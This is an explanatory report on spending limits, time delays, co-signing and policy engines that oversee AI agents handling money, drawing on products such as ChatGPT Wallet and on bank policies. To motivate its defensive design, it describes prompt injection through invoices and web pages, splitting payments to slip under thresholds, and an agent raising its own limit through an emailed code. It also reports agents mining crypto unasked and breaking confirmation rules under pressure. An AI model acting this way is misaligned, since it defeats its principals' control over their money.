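# Spending limits, time delays and co-signing as oversight for AI agents that handle money

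## How AI agents hold money, and three ways to limit them

A financially autonomous agent is an AI system that can start payments or trades itself, using money or credit from its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. It might pay a company's suppliers, book flights or trade cryptocurrency overnight. Automatic payments are much older, but a standing order to pay the electricity bill on the 15th leaves nothing to decide. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the trade group for US retail banks, contrasts such an order with an instruction to find and buy the best laptop under $500 for a 13-year-old. In the laptop case, the principal gives conditional permission in advance and is not present when the agent pays.

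*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the security of these agents, distinguishes four levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, the agent only advises. At the second, it carries out pre-approved kinds of transaction within strict limits, and people approve the exceptions. At the third, it transacts widely under a policy, and people review the results from time to time. At the highest, it runs a whole portfolio, and people set only the goals and outer constraints. Spending limits, time delays and co-signing let a principal choose the level for each payment, so the same agent can make a $40 payment on its own but be closely supervised when it makes a $40,000 one.

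### How an agent comes to control money

An AI system has no legal identity, so it cannot open a bank account. Xu notes in *The Agent Economy* (2026) that today's agents depend on a human who holds the account or the keys. That human can share control in several ways.

A card token stands in for card details. The agent presents the token to the shop, and the charge goes to the principal's card without the agent ever seeing the card number. ChatGPT Wallet works this way, according to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026). An agent's card can permit a single transaction or carry a recurring budget, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026).

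A principal can delegate access to a bank account by giving the agent a login or a more restricted credential, which the agent uses to send instructions to the bank. The bank can still refuse or hold a payment. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) argues that companies' agents need permission to draw on funds, not money of their own.

A cryptocurrency key is a secret number that lets whoever has it sign transactions. The network checks the signature and the balance, but not who or what signed. Xu counts this as an advantage because both people and software can generate keys without showing identification. It also means that an agent with the only key to a wallet effectively controls all the money in it.

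A smart-contract account is a program on a blockchain that holds its own balance and releases funds only when a request meets the rules in its code. Those rules might let an agent's key make only small payments to known addresses.

### Which payments can be taken back

Card payments are easier to reverse than cryptocurrency payments. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tells consumers that card companies have a process for disputing a purchase, whereas a cryptocurrency payment usually comes back only if the recipient returns it. In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, Marino and Juels (2025) attribute this to the design of the ledger, which prevents anyone from erasing a transaction once enough of the network's computers have accepted it. They list some exceptions. Issuers of some stablecoins (tokens that track an ordinary currency) can freeze funds, and Ethereum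 has had at least one rollback. Neither is a reliable way for a principal to recover a payment sent to the wrong address.

The fastest bank transfers are the hardest to reverse. Visions Federal Credit Union, in *What if I send an instant payment transaction to the incorrect account*, warns members that instant payments are final, whether sent through the Federal Reserve's FedNow service or the rival Real-Time Payments network. Under the federal rule in eCFR's *Funds Transfers Through the FedNow Service* (2022), the recipient's bank must credit the money immediately once it accepts the payment. Before accepting, it may ask for more time if it has reasonable cause to believe that the recipient is not entitled to the money. The sending bank may not date a FedNow order for a later day unless the Reserve Bank has agreed in writing, so a principal who wants a delay must arrange it before the order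 is sent.

Whether the principal gets the money back also depends on whether the law treats the payment as authorised. Benton's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (2025) describes how US law limits consumers' losses. Someone who reports a stolen debit card within two business days of learning of the theft loses at most $50. Someone who reports it later, but within 60 days of the bank's sending the statement, loses at most $500. After those 60 days, the consumer's liability has no cap for transfers made before the bank learns of the theft. But these limits apply only to unauthorised transfers. According to *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Goodwin, a consumer who gives an agent credentials to make payments has presumptively authorised what the agent does with them, even if the consumer didn't intend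 it. Goodwin considers the law between customer and bank largely settled. The Consumer Bankers Association is more cautious, saying only that consumers "may be liable for mistakes their agents make".

Credit cards give a buyer more protection, since the buyer can dispute goods that were not as agreed, and in practice the merchant then bears the loss. Businesses have less protection when they send wires and commercial payment orders. Goodwin explains that under the state laws governing these payments, an order generally binds the customer if the bank followed the agreed security procedure in good faith, even if nobody authorised the order. A company should probably assume that it can't recover money its agent wires to a fraudster, and focus on stopping such payments in the minutes or days before they are sent.

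### Three causes of a bad payment

Marino and Juels sort harm from AI into error, misuse and misalignment. For payments, the useful version of this division is between an agent that makes a mistake, one that an outsider has manipulated, and one that departs from its instructions without outside influence.

Their example of error is an agent called Lobstar Wilde, which tried to tip someone $100 in cryptocurrency but sent tokens worth $450,000. Mao and colleagues describe one way such errors can happen: the agent reasons correctly about what to pay, then gets a unit conversion or an encoding wrong when it writes the payment instruction. A crude cap on payment size would have stopped this transfer, since an agent that makes a mistake isn't trying to get round the cap. But a cap doesn't prevent poor judgement about a purchase at a normal price. Goodwin imagines an agent that books a connecting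 flight exactly to specification but leaves the passenger only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. Only a better-specified instruction or a person checking the itinerary would prevent that.

Manipulation by an outsider usually means prompt injection, in which an agent reads text planted in something like an email or web page and takes it as an instruction. Mao and colleagues describe attackers hiding such text in news articles, in the names of crypto tokens and in messages from other agents. Planted text can also enter an agent's long-term memory and steer it weeks later. If an agent pays invoices, any invoice could contain planted text, because outsiders write them. Marino and Juels report that an agent called AIxbt sent $100,000 worth of ether to an attacker after what they call a command injection. Attackers can also adapt to a limit, so someone who knows or guesses that payments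 under $500 go through unchecked will ask for $490. A spending limit still caps the damage, but a more direct defence is an allowlist, which restricts the agent to listed payees and contracts, because the attacker's account is unlikely to be on it.

There is less evidence, at least for payments, of agents departing from their instructions unprompted. Marino and Juels cite researchers at Alibaba who discovered that an agent they were developing had opened covert network tunnels to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. The agent made no payments, so the case supports the worry that an agent may seek resources unasked but does not show that it will misdirect its principal's money. An agent that did so would be harder to contain than one that blunders, because it could plan around the rules, for example by dividing payments or writing the reviewer a persuasive justification. Marino and Juels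 want research into how agents might deceive people into "rubber-stamp approval". The control has to be out of the agent's reach, and a human approver needs to see the original invoice as well as the agent's account of it.

### The controls

A value threshold is the amount above which a payment needs more than the agent's own decision. Checking it means comparing two numbers, which takes no judgement and no record of earlier payments. Because the check ignores earlier payments, a $500 threshold doesn't limit how many payments of $500 or less the agent can make. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) criticises a new product for having controls that cover single payments but not sequences of them.

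A cumulative limit caps the total an agent may spend in a period, whatever the size of each payment. The system must keep a running total. If the agent has already spent S today and the daily cap is L, a new payment of amount a goes through only if S + a ≤ L. The principal can also use the cap to calculate the worst case. If a fault goes unnoticed for D days, the agent can lose at most D × L, which is $20,000 for a daily cap of $2,000 and a fault that goes unnoticed for ten days.

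A time delay puts a fixed wait between the decision to pay and the movement of money, so that someone can review the payment and cancel it. On a blockchain, this is done with a timelock, code that holds an approved transaction for a fixed time. If nobody cancels the payment during the wait, it goes through, so a delay can stop bad payments only if someone is watching for them.

With co-signing, a payment needs approval from a person or system other than the agent, and the money stays where it is if the co-signer does nothing. In banks, where this is called maker-checker or dual control, one person enters a payment and another approves it. In cryptocurrency, a multisignature wallet, or multisig, moves funds only when a required number of its keyholders have signed. If an agent has one key to a two-of-three wallet and two managers have the others, the agent cannot pay alone, but the managers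 can pay without it. Mao and colleagues warn that collecting signatures may be too slow for fast trading.

### Why the limit must sit outside the agent

The easiest way to impose any of these rules is to write it into the agent's instructions, such as "never pay more than $500 without asking." But a language model receives its instructions as text, alongside the invoices, emails and web pages in the rest of its input. An agent can misread the rule, text planted in the input can override it, and an agent pursuing a different goal can ignore it. In each case, the fault that causes the bad payment also disables the safeguard.

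A policy engine avoids this. It is ordinary software outside the agent that checks each requested payment against fixed rules and refuses those that break them, so persuasive text in an invoice cannot get a payment of 18,000 past a limit of 500. But the engine only works if payments have to pass through it. An agent that holds the wallet's key can bypass the engine by signing a transaction and sending it straight to the network. The engine, the bank or a smart contract must therefore hold the credential that moves the money, and the agent must not be able to raise its own limits, add names to the allowlist or act as its own co-signer.

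### An invoice-paying agent

In this invented example, a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers by bank transfer, and a policy engine holds the bank credentials. The agent can make payments of up to $500 each on its own, to a total of $2,000 a day. Payments above $500 and up to $5,000 wait 24 hours. Anything larger needs a human co-signer.

On Monday a $320 bill for printer toner arrives. The agent matches it to an order and sends the engine a request with the payee, the amount and the invoice number. Because $320 is under the threshold and the day's total is still below $2,000, the engine pays at once. No person sees the bill unless someone later reads the log.

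Tuesday's invoice is for $2,400 of air conditioning repairs. The agent submits it at ten in the morning, and the engine queues the payment and notifies the bookkeeper, who has until ten on Wednesday to cancel. If the account number differs from the one on the last invoice, a bookkeeper who opens the notice can call the repair firm to check. If nobody reads the notice, the engine pays on Wednesday morning, even if the account doesn't belong to the repair firm.

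Thursday's invoice is for an $18,000 server. The engine holds the payment until the finance manager compares the invoice with the purchase order and signs. If the manager is on holiday, the supplier has to wait and may well complain.

### Where the rival views part

One alternative to tiers like these is to require approval for every purchase. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a product that requires a security check for each one, though Steele reports that OpenAI wants agents to have more control in time. A tiered system requires approval only above a limit. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) gives the example of coding agents that could eventually buy computing services on their own within limits their users set.

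Others would have the principal digitally sign a mandate in advance, stating what an agent may buy and on what conditions. They object that a limit on the amount does little to control what the money is spent on. PYMNTS observes that an agent can stay within a corporate card's limit and still exceed its authority to purchase. Wagman (2026) writes in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes a related problem for banks, which may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. A mandate sent with the payment could show them.

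These views differ mainly over two disputed points, splitting and the quality of human review. Splitting means dividing one large payment into several that each fall below a threshold. In the invented company, a $6,000 invoice paid as two transfers of $3,000 never reaches the finance manager, and a $1,500 bill paid in three parts goes out the same day. This is mainly a problem for people who favour limits, because there is no threshold to avoid if every payment needs approval. The quality of review matters most for people who want every payment approved, since a person who must confirm two hundred payments a week may stop reading them.

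## The case for human approval of every payment

Under this rule, the agent finds the goods and adds them to the basket, then waits for a person to approve the payment, whether it is $4 or $4,000.

The main advantage of having a person approve every payment is that there is no threshold to game. An attacker gains nothing by asking for $490 instead of $500. Someone who splits a $6,000 invoice into twenty payments of $300 has to get twenty requests past a person instead of one, and twenty requests to pay the same payee look odd to anyone who reads them. The principal also doesn't have to guess where to set a limit.

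Approval also produces evidence of consent. Without it, the presumption of authorisation that Goodwin describes could leave a customer who gave a vague instruction in March having to pay for a strange purchase in June. An approval covers much less, because it records only that the customer saw specific items at a specific price and agreed to buy them. This evidence can also hurt the customer, since someone who approves the wrong flight in a hurry will struggle to dispute it later.

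Existing card protections fit this arrangement with little change. Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, said in June 2026 that Visa would settle disputes over agents' purchases as it does any others, by asking whether the consumer intended to buy and whether the merchant processed the sale correctly. Ortutay and Sweet (2026), in *Visa thinks it’s a great idea for AI agents to shop*, report that Forestell saw one case where this might change, when both answers are yes but "something happened in the middle". His example of a purchase was a customer who asks ChatGPT for wireless headphones under $150. Suppose the agent buys a $140 pair that doesn't work with the customer's phone. The customer did want headphones, and the shop did sell what the agent ordered. If the customer has to look at the exact pair before paying, there is much less room for error between the request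 and the sale. Without that step, nobody has settled who bears the loss, as The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* points out.

### How ChatGPT Wallet asks for approval

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which it built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, on 13 November 2026. The wallet works with dots, OpenAI's always-on personal agents. It is initially available only to adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US with a US-issued card.

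*OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) describes how users approve purchases. The user adds a card once. When a dot is ready to buy something, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan. The approval creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy. The card network issues a payment token only after this approval. The token has its own card number, security code and expiry date, so the shop doesn't see the real card's details.

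The order of these steps matters because the token comes last. Suppose a dot is comparing prices and reads a web page with planted instructions. It might fill the basket with an attacker's goods, but it has no token to pay with until the user approves, and it can't supply the user's face or fingerprint. An agent with a standing card token could pay before anyone checked the basket.

For this to work, the approval screen has to show what the shop will charge for. If the agent supplied the list of items, it could be manipulated into showing the user one basket and buying another. The token also needs to be hard to reuse, since an agent that kept a working card number after an approved purchase could go on spending. The Next Web reports that Visa's June plan with OpenAI included card credentials bound to a specific agent. Binding them this way would stop a thief from using them elsewhere but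 wouldn't by itself stop the agent from using them twice.

According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026), cardholders keep their usual protections for eligible disputes, such as one over a defective item, and businesses still handle returns and customer service. But Constantin reports that OpenAI warns risk systems can mistake an agent's purchase for fraud, so a shop may decline or cancel a purchase the user has approved. Some companies refuse agents altogether. United Airlines announced in the week of the launch that it would restrict them, and Amazon had already moved to block Meta's shopping assistant, Muse.

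OpenAI sees approval of every purchase as temporary. It expects users eventually to "delegate purchases entirely to their agent", in a phrase Steele quotes. Users would set limits on spending, categories of goods or the period in which the agent may buy, and would approve those purchases in advance with biometric checks and clear records. OpenAI's product is the best-known one that requires approval for everything, but these plans make it weak support for a permanent rule. OpenAI says it is starting with a small group to learn, and approving each purchase is a sensible way to do that. Other companies already leave the choice to the user. PayBox, a wallet for agents from the cryptocurrency payments company MoonPay, lets users either limit the agent to purchases under $100 or require a notice before any purchase, according to Fortune (2026).

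### The banks that shut agents out

In October 2026, several large US banks said they didn't want outside agents involved in payments at all. This is stricter than the approach in ChatGPT Wallet, which lets an agent prepare a payment for a person to approve.

Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, said on 13 October that the bank would not let outside agents operate inside customers' accounts. According to Faridi (2026), in *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts*, Dimon said unrestricted access would endanger both the customers and the bank. Citigroup and Bank of America imposed similar limits. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that the banks will all let outside agents see accounts but not move money on their own.

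Rick Wurster, chief executive of the brokerage Charles Schwab, objected to clients giving their passwords to Muse, the AI agent Meta unveiled in September. He said neither Schwab nor the client could control what Muse did next. McKay (2026), in *After Muse Launch, U.S. Banks Are Saying Hell No to AI Agents*, quotes him from a television interview: "something could go wrong and who's liable?" Schwab lets clients connect language models through a route it controls, and some clients trade that way, but the models may not transfer money. Cohen (2026), in *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*, contrasts this with Robinhood, a rival brokerage that announced in May that customers could connect outside agents to trade shares and make credit card purchases without approving each one.

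Schwab's distinction between trading and transferring makes some sense. A bad trade can lose a lot of money, but whatever is left stays in the client's account, whereas a transfer can send the whole balance to a stranger.

On 22 October, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Scoop* that major banks were finding unauthorised agents inside customers' accounts. Mills's unnamed sources said that some of these agents had tried to do things that seemed independent of their users' instructions. Some agents had contacted call centres. In most cases the customer had given the agent a login and permission to use it, which breaks most banks' rules. The same sources said that Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents, and a spokesperson for the bank said that it had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms".

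That denial is narrower than it may look. An agent that logs in with its user's permission is unauthorised from the bank's point of view but isn't necessarily rogue, so Morgan Stanley could have seen many unauthorised logins and no rogue agents. The report of agents acting independently is harder to assess. Mills gives no figures for accounts or losses, and a bank that sees an unexpected action usually doesn't know what the customer asked for, so it can't tell whether the agent acted on its own or followed a sloppy instruction.

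Banks struggle to tell a customer's agent from a thief because both can log in with the customer's username and password. A bank might once have treated software-like behaviour as a sign of fraud, but a legitimate agent behaves like software too. One executive told Mills that the bank had trouble telling agents apart and working out whether a user had authorised an agent or the agent had got into the account by itself. A bank that can't tell whether an agent is authorised has to either accept or block authorised and unauthorised agents alike.

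Most banks instead offer, or are moving towards, read-only access. The agent can see balances and transactions, as budgeting apps such as Quicken already do, but it can't act on them. An intruder who takes over the agent can see the customer's finances but can't move any money. The customer has to make each payment personally, which is a stricter requirement than approving a payment the agent has prepared. The agent can still do harm by giving the customer wrong information. If it reads a forged invoice, it may pass on the forger's account number, and the customer may copy that number into the bank's app.

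### Why approving everything may not last

An agent is useful largely because it can work while its principal does something else. If it finds a cheap flight at three in the morning, the fare may disappear before anyone wakes up to approve it. For very small payments, approval can cost more than the purchase. If a person's time is worth $30 an hour, taking twenty seconds to approve a two-cent data request costs about 17 cents.

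This objection is weaker for ordinary shopping. People can spend an evening choosing a couch, but paying for it takes a minute. An agent that does the searching and then asks for a fingerprint to approve the payment still saves them most of the evening. Forestell (2026), in *Your AI Just Bought You a Couch. Are You Okay with That?*, writes that people are happy to let AI recommend the couch but find letting it make the purchase more complicated.

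Fatigue is a bigger worry, and researchers have measured it in other kinds of repetitive checking. Visa expected that for most early purchases, the agent would send the customer a notification to approve. Forestell suggested in June that after a thousand of those, the agent might ask, "Do you want me to just not check?" Visa makes money when people pay by card, so it has a reason to hope they say yes. But a customer who has approved a thousand routine orders might well be glad to stop.

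A thousand good purchases give a customer only limited grounds for trusting the agent. Even if the purchases were independent and the customer checked them all, a record of no bad ones would still be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of about three bad purchases in a thousand. Most households could accept that rate for items like paper towels. The record also comes from ordinary shopping, so it is weak evidence of how the agent would respond to text an attacker wrote to fool it. And if the customer stopped reading requests after the fiftieth, only fifty purchases were checked, even if the log shows a thousand approvals.

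A strict ban has a different weakness. Customers who want an agent to pay their bills may hand over their passwords anyway if their bank offers no approved way to arrange it. This is how most of the agents in Mills's report gained access. Several bank executives told Mills that they would need a middle ground because customers will want to use agents, but that being permissive was too risky for now.

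### When approval is worth the trouble

Defenders of approval can reply that few people make enough purchases through agents to get tired of approving them. Fortune reported in July 2026 that such purchases were growing fast but still a tiny percentage of online commerce. Someone whose agent buys five things a week can check them all in a couple of minutes. Wurster said in late October that Schwab was blocking a given agent perhaps 30 to 50 times a week, which is very little for a large brokerage. That figure probably understates demand, since it leaves out agents that passed for human and clients who never tried because they knew about the ban. Still, it doesn't suggest that many clients are eager to let an agent run their accounts.

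They can also point to payments that nobody can take back. A rough calculation shows why these are different. Let p be the chance that a payment is bad, q the chance that the reviewer catches a bad one, a the amount, r the share of a loss that the principal would recover anyway, and c the cost of the reviewer's time. Approval pays for itself when

p × q × a × (1 − r) > c.

Suppose that one payment in a thousand is bad and that reviewers catch half of the bad ones. For a $20,000 wire that can't be recovered, checking saves $10 on average, while two minutes of a reviewer's time at $30 an hour costs $1. For a $40 card purchase where the buyer would get back 90% of a loss, checking saves a fifth of a cent on average, while even a five-second glance costs about four cents. These inputs are invented, but they would have to be badly wrong to reverse either result.

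By this calculation, ChatGPT Wallet requires approval where it saves the least money, on card purchases that the buyer can often dispute. OpenAI could answer that nobody yet knows p for a new kind of agent, and that a clear record of consent is worth having even for small sums. Those are good reasons to start by requiring approval for every payment, but they weaken as the agent builds up a record and the number of purchases rises. The argument from irreversible payments doesn't weaken in that way, but it supports approval only for payments that are large and hard to recover. It gives little reason to require a fingerprint for a $12 phone charger, and exempting such small purchases brings back a threshold that can be gamed.

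## The case for letting agents pay alone below a limit

Many payments are too small to justify the time a careful review takes. Suppose a company's agent makes 200 payments a week, of which 180 average $60 and 20 average $3,000, and that checking an invoice against its order takes eight minutes. Checking all 200 takes almost 27 hours, while checking only the 20 large ones takes less than three hours and covers 85% of the money. At $30 an hour, the company would pay $720 a week to have someone check the other $10,800, which makes sense only if more than one dollar in fifteen would otherwise be lost. It would probably do better to spend some of those hours on the large payments, for example by phoning suppliers to confirm their account numbers.

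### Signing limits and small card payments

Companies already reserve their managers' attention for larger purchases. A clerk may be free to order stationery, while a new server needs a department head's signature and a lease needs the finance director's. Fireblocks, whose software holds cryptocurrency for institutions, compares its controls on agents to human procurement, with a limit per purchase, a budget, a list of approved vendors and an approval step for large amounts. But a firm has less reason to trust an agent with $1,000 than to trust its office manager with the same sum, because an employee who abuses a signing limit can lose the job or face prosecution and an agent can't.

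European payments law has a similar rule for people spending their own money. Banks and card issuers must normally ask a customer who pays online for at least two kinds of proof: something the customer knows (such as a password), has (such as a phone) or is (such as a fingerprint). The law calls this strong customer authentication. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (European Commission, 2018) lets them skip it for a remote payment of up to €30 if the customer's earlier payments since the last authentication total no more than €100 or number no more than five. For contactless payments in shops, the limits are €50, €150 and five payments. The EBA, the EU's banking authority, raised the limit for remote payments from €10 in its earlier draft to €30.

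If the €30 limit stood alone, a thief with stolen card details could make €29 payments all year. The running total stops the thief after a handful. It resets only when the customer authenticates, so the unchecked payments stop if the customer never does. Under a daily cap, which resets at midnight regardless, losses grow with every day that a fault goes unnoticed. A principal could copy the European rule by giving an agent $500 at a time and renewing it only after reading the log.

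The same regulation has a counterpart to the allowlist, a list of trusted payees that customers can keep with their bank. The bank must authenticate the customer when they create or change the list, but may let later payments to those payees through without a check. Adding a name is the risky step, because every later payment to that name gets less scrutiny.

The exemption is still in force, though the EU is replacing its payment rules. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, adopted the new package on 29 October 2026. None of it is law until the European Parliament has held its second reading and the EU has published the text (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). The new regulation will start to apply 18 to 21 months after publication, according to *Ue*, a report by the Italian news agency Radiocor. The present figures will therefore probably last until at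 least the middle of 2028.

### How a policy engine decides

Suppose the invoice-paying company described earlier adds an allowlist of suppliers. When the agent asks to make a payment, the policy engine works through three questions in order:

1. Is the payee on the allowlist? If not, the engine refers the request to a person, since a new payee might be a real supplier or a fraudster.
2. Is the amount $500 or less? If it is more than $500 but no more than $5,000, the engine holds the payment for 24 hours. If it is larger, the engine refers it to the finance manager.
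3. Would the payment take the day's total above $2,000? If so, the engine refers it to a person.

A payment that clears all three goes out at once.

*AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes an open-source engine for cryptocurrency payments that runs eight checks. They cover the amount, the time of day, the payee, the blockchain, the type of transaction, whether the agent has paid under this policy before, the balance left afterwards and the running totals. If a payment fails any check, the engine sends it to the principal's phone for a decision. The running totals come last because that check reserves money from the budget, and running it earlier would reserve money for payments that a later check might reject.

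An engine also has to check the transaction itself, because an agent under an attacker's control could describe a payment as $5 while submitting a transaction for $5,000. Wang's engine ignores the description and reads the payee and amount from the transaction it is about to sign. If it can't read the transaction, it refers the payment to the principal.

A principal can still undo all this by writing careless policies. In Wang's design, an agent may have several policies, and a payment goes through if any one of them allows it. This makes it easy to give each supplier its own limit, but one broad policy that someone wrote for an emergency and forgot to remove would override all the narrow ones. Wang's targets for a proposed test are that the engine block at least 90% of unauthorised payments and stop or refer no more than 5% of legitimate ones.

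Some experimental evidence supports enforcing such rules in software rather than through the agent's instructions. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) tested airline service agents that had to get an explicit "yes" from a customer before changing a booking. The customers, played by another language model, at first refused to say it and told the agent to get on with it. When the rule existed only in the instructions, an agent running on OpenAI's gpt-4.1 broke it in 13 of 50 tasks, and one running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 broke it in 29 of 128 runs. Neither agent broke the rule when software withheld the booking tools until the customer said yes, but this was guaranteed because the software and the scoring used the same test for a yes. The failures under pressure are more informative, since the instructions had worked with cooperative customers. The experiment involved booking changes, but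 an agent that a customer can hurry past a confirmation could presumably be hurried past a spending limit too.

### Keeping the running total

The period for a cumulative limit can be fixed or rolling. With a fixed daily limit of $2,000, an agent can spend $2,000 at one minute to midnight and another $2,000 two minutes later. A rolling limit counts spending in the 24 hours before each request, so the agent can never spend more than $2,000 in any 24 hours. This changes the worst-case estimate of D × L for a fault that lasts D days under a daily limit L. A ten-day fault that starts at noon on a Monday touches eleven calendar days, so a fixed limit would allow losses of $22,000, compared with $20,000 under a rolling limit.

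Rolling limits take slightly more work because the engine has to store the time and amount of each recent payment. Wang's engine uses rolling windows for its daily and weekly limits and a calendar month for its longest limit. An agent can still spend a whole rolling limit at once. Wang warns that if an agent may pay only during certain hours, an attacker could queue payments and spend the whole day's budget within seconds of those hours starting.

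A less obvious problem is that simultaneous requests can take an agent over its limit. Suppose the agent has spent $1,700 of its $2,000, and two requests for $250 arrive together. The engine checks the first and approves it, since $1,700 + $250 is within the limit. Before recording that payment, it checks the second against the same $1,700 and approves that too. The total is now $2,200, although each check was correct for the recorded total.

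The remedy is to reserve the money in the same step as the check. The check on the second request then uses a total of $1,950, and the request fails. Wang's engine does this and keeps the reservation unless signing fails. Once a signed transaction leaves the engine, the agent could send it to the network at any time, so releasing the reserved money would let the agent spend it twice.

Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, found that when several agents drew on one budget at the same time, they overspent in 30 out of 30 runs if there was no lock to make each request wait for the one before it. Three versions with proper safeguards, including an ordinary counter with a lock, never overspent. Khan also built a more elaborate safeguard in Rust, a programming language that rejects some unsafe ways of sharing a budget before the program can run. For a single agent, a four-line counter kept to the cap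 just as well.

Agents that hand work to other agents need similar care. Sikaroudi's software deducts a helper's allowance from the budget of the agent that hired it, so that the two can't spend the same money. The rule is sound, but an early version of the code mistakenly accepted negative allowances, so an agent with $100 could have given a helper minus $50 and ended up with $150. Sikaroudi fixed this small oversight in the next version.

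### Sixty-three overspent budgets

Khan's main contribution is a catalogue of 63 cases from 2023 to 2026 in which agents ran over budget. Khan searched the public issue trackers of 21 established open-source projects for building agents, using words such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop". Of 167 candidate reports, 110 were relevant. Of these, 63 were confirmed overruns, and most of the rest were developers admitting that their software lacked a spending control or users asking for one.

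A second person classified the reports independently. The two agreed closely on the type of report, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They scored only 0.44 on the cause, so the counts by cause are rough. The largest group, 27 of the 110 reports, involved retry loops, in which the agent repeats a failing request and pays for every attempt. Another 22 reports concerned costs that users couldn't see properly, and in 12 the software had no way to set a budget.

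Retry loops are a strong reason for cumulative limits. Each attempt may cost only a few cents, too little for any sensible cap on single payments to block, but the attempts can add up to thousands of dollars before anyone notices. A cumulative limit stops the loop even if the loop goes undetected.

Khan went looking for overruns, so the catalogue doesn't show how common they are. In a second search, of 20 popular projects chosen without regard to budgets, Khan found probable cases in 12. That suggests the problem is widespread among projects, but it doesn't give a rate per agent or per dollar. The sums were also modest, with the largest reported loss at about $2,150. The catalogue is good evidence that agents overspend by repeating themselves, but it has little bearing on fraud, because the money went on bills for AI models and other online services, not to the wrong payee.

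Metered services of this kind also make reservations harder. An engine can reserve the exact amount of an invoice, but the price of a request to a language model depends partly on how long the answer turns out to be. To be safe, Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual cost, which could stop an agent while much of its budget was unspent.

### What Fireblocks, Circle and Visa offer

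Circle, which issues the dollar stablecoin USDC, and Fireblocks both document controls for agents that pay in cryptocurrency. Axios reported in June 2026 that Visa and OpenAI planned to let users set limits but didn't yet know exactly what users would see. The ChatGPT Wallet that followed in November asks users to approve every purchase instead.

| | Fireblocks | Circle | Visa with OpenAI (June 2026 plan) |
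|---|---|---|---|
| Single payments | Cap on each | Cap on each | Spending caps that the user sets |
| Running total | Hourly or daily cap | Daily, weekly and monthly caps | Details not settled |
| Payees | Allowlist | Allowlists and blocklists | Restrictions on merchants |
| Large payments | Human approver above a threshold | Refusal above the cap | Approval rules that the user sets |
| Changing a rule | Two approvers recommended | Code sent by email | Details not settled |

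Circle and Fireblocks differ most when a principal sets no rules. Circle limits a new agent wallet to 100 USDC a month. Fireblocks' agent software has no built-in spending limit. It can check that the account holds enough money, but it then pays whatever the merchant asks unless the principal has written a rule against it. Fireblocks therefore advises companies to keep little money in the agent's account and top it up on a schedule, since the agent can't spend more than the balance. Robinhood customers who let agents trade similarly fund a separate account for them, according to Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026).

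Circle's caps have gaps that a principal might not expect. They count only USDC and EURC, Circle's euro stablecoin, so they don't limit spending of other tokens in the wallet. They also can't fully control allowances, which are blockchain permissions for someone else to withdraw tokens later. Circle counts the full amount of a new allowance against the cap. But if an allowance existed before the principal set the cap, its holder can withdraw the money without going through Circle.

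The emailed code is another possible weak point. Circle sends it to the address the principal used to set up the agent's session. Many people want an agent that can read their email, and an agent with access to that inbox could use the code to approve a higher limit for itself. Fireblocks advises requiring two approvers for any change, which avoids this problem as long as neither approver is the agent.

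Only Visa's plan offers much help after a bad payment, because Visa would handle refunds and disputes. Fireblocks warns that its agents' transfers are irreversible. A company could therefore reasonably set a higher limit for an agent that pays by card than for one that pays in stablecoins.

### Where to set the threshold

The calculation that favoured checking a $20,000 wire over a $40 card purchase can also produce a threshold. Assume for now that nobody can recover a bad payment. Let p again be the chance that a payment is bad and c the cost of a review, and let d be the chance that review catches a bad payment. Reviewing an amount x pays for itself when p × d × x > c, so review breaks even at

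T = c / (p × d).

An eight-minute review at $30 an hour costs $4. If 1% of payments are bad and reviewers catch 80% of those, T = 4 / (0.01 × 0.8) = $500. If the principal could recover 90% of a loss, as with some card purchases, T would rise to $5,000.

A company doesn't need to know p and d separately, because p × d is the share of all payments that reviewers catch as bad. If they catch eight in a thousand, T is $500, whether they caught eight of ten bad payments or eight of sixteen. A company could therefore review its agent's first thousand payments, use the catch rate to estimate T, and then stop reviewing payments below it. If it caught no bad payments, the 95% upper limit on the catch rate would be about three in a thousand, which puts T at roughly $1,300 or more.

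But reviewers also catch nothing when they have stopped reading. The formula would then give a higher threshold, and so even less review, although the agent was no safer. A company that sets its threshold this way needs separate evidence that its reviewers are paying attention.

The formula also treats the payment amount as the entire possible loss. A $40 payment might commit the company to a two-year subscription that costs $960 in total. The engine would have to compare the full commitment with the threshold, but the payment request may not show that commitment.

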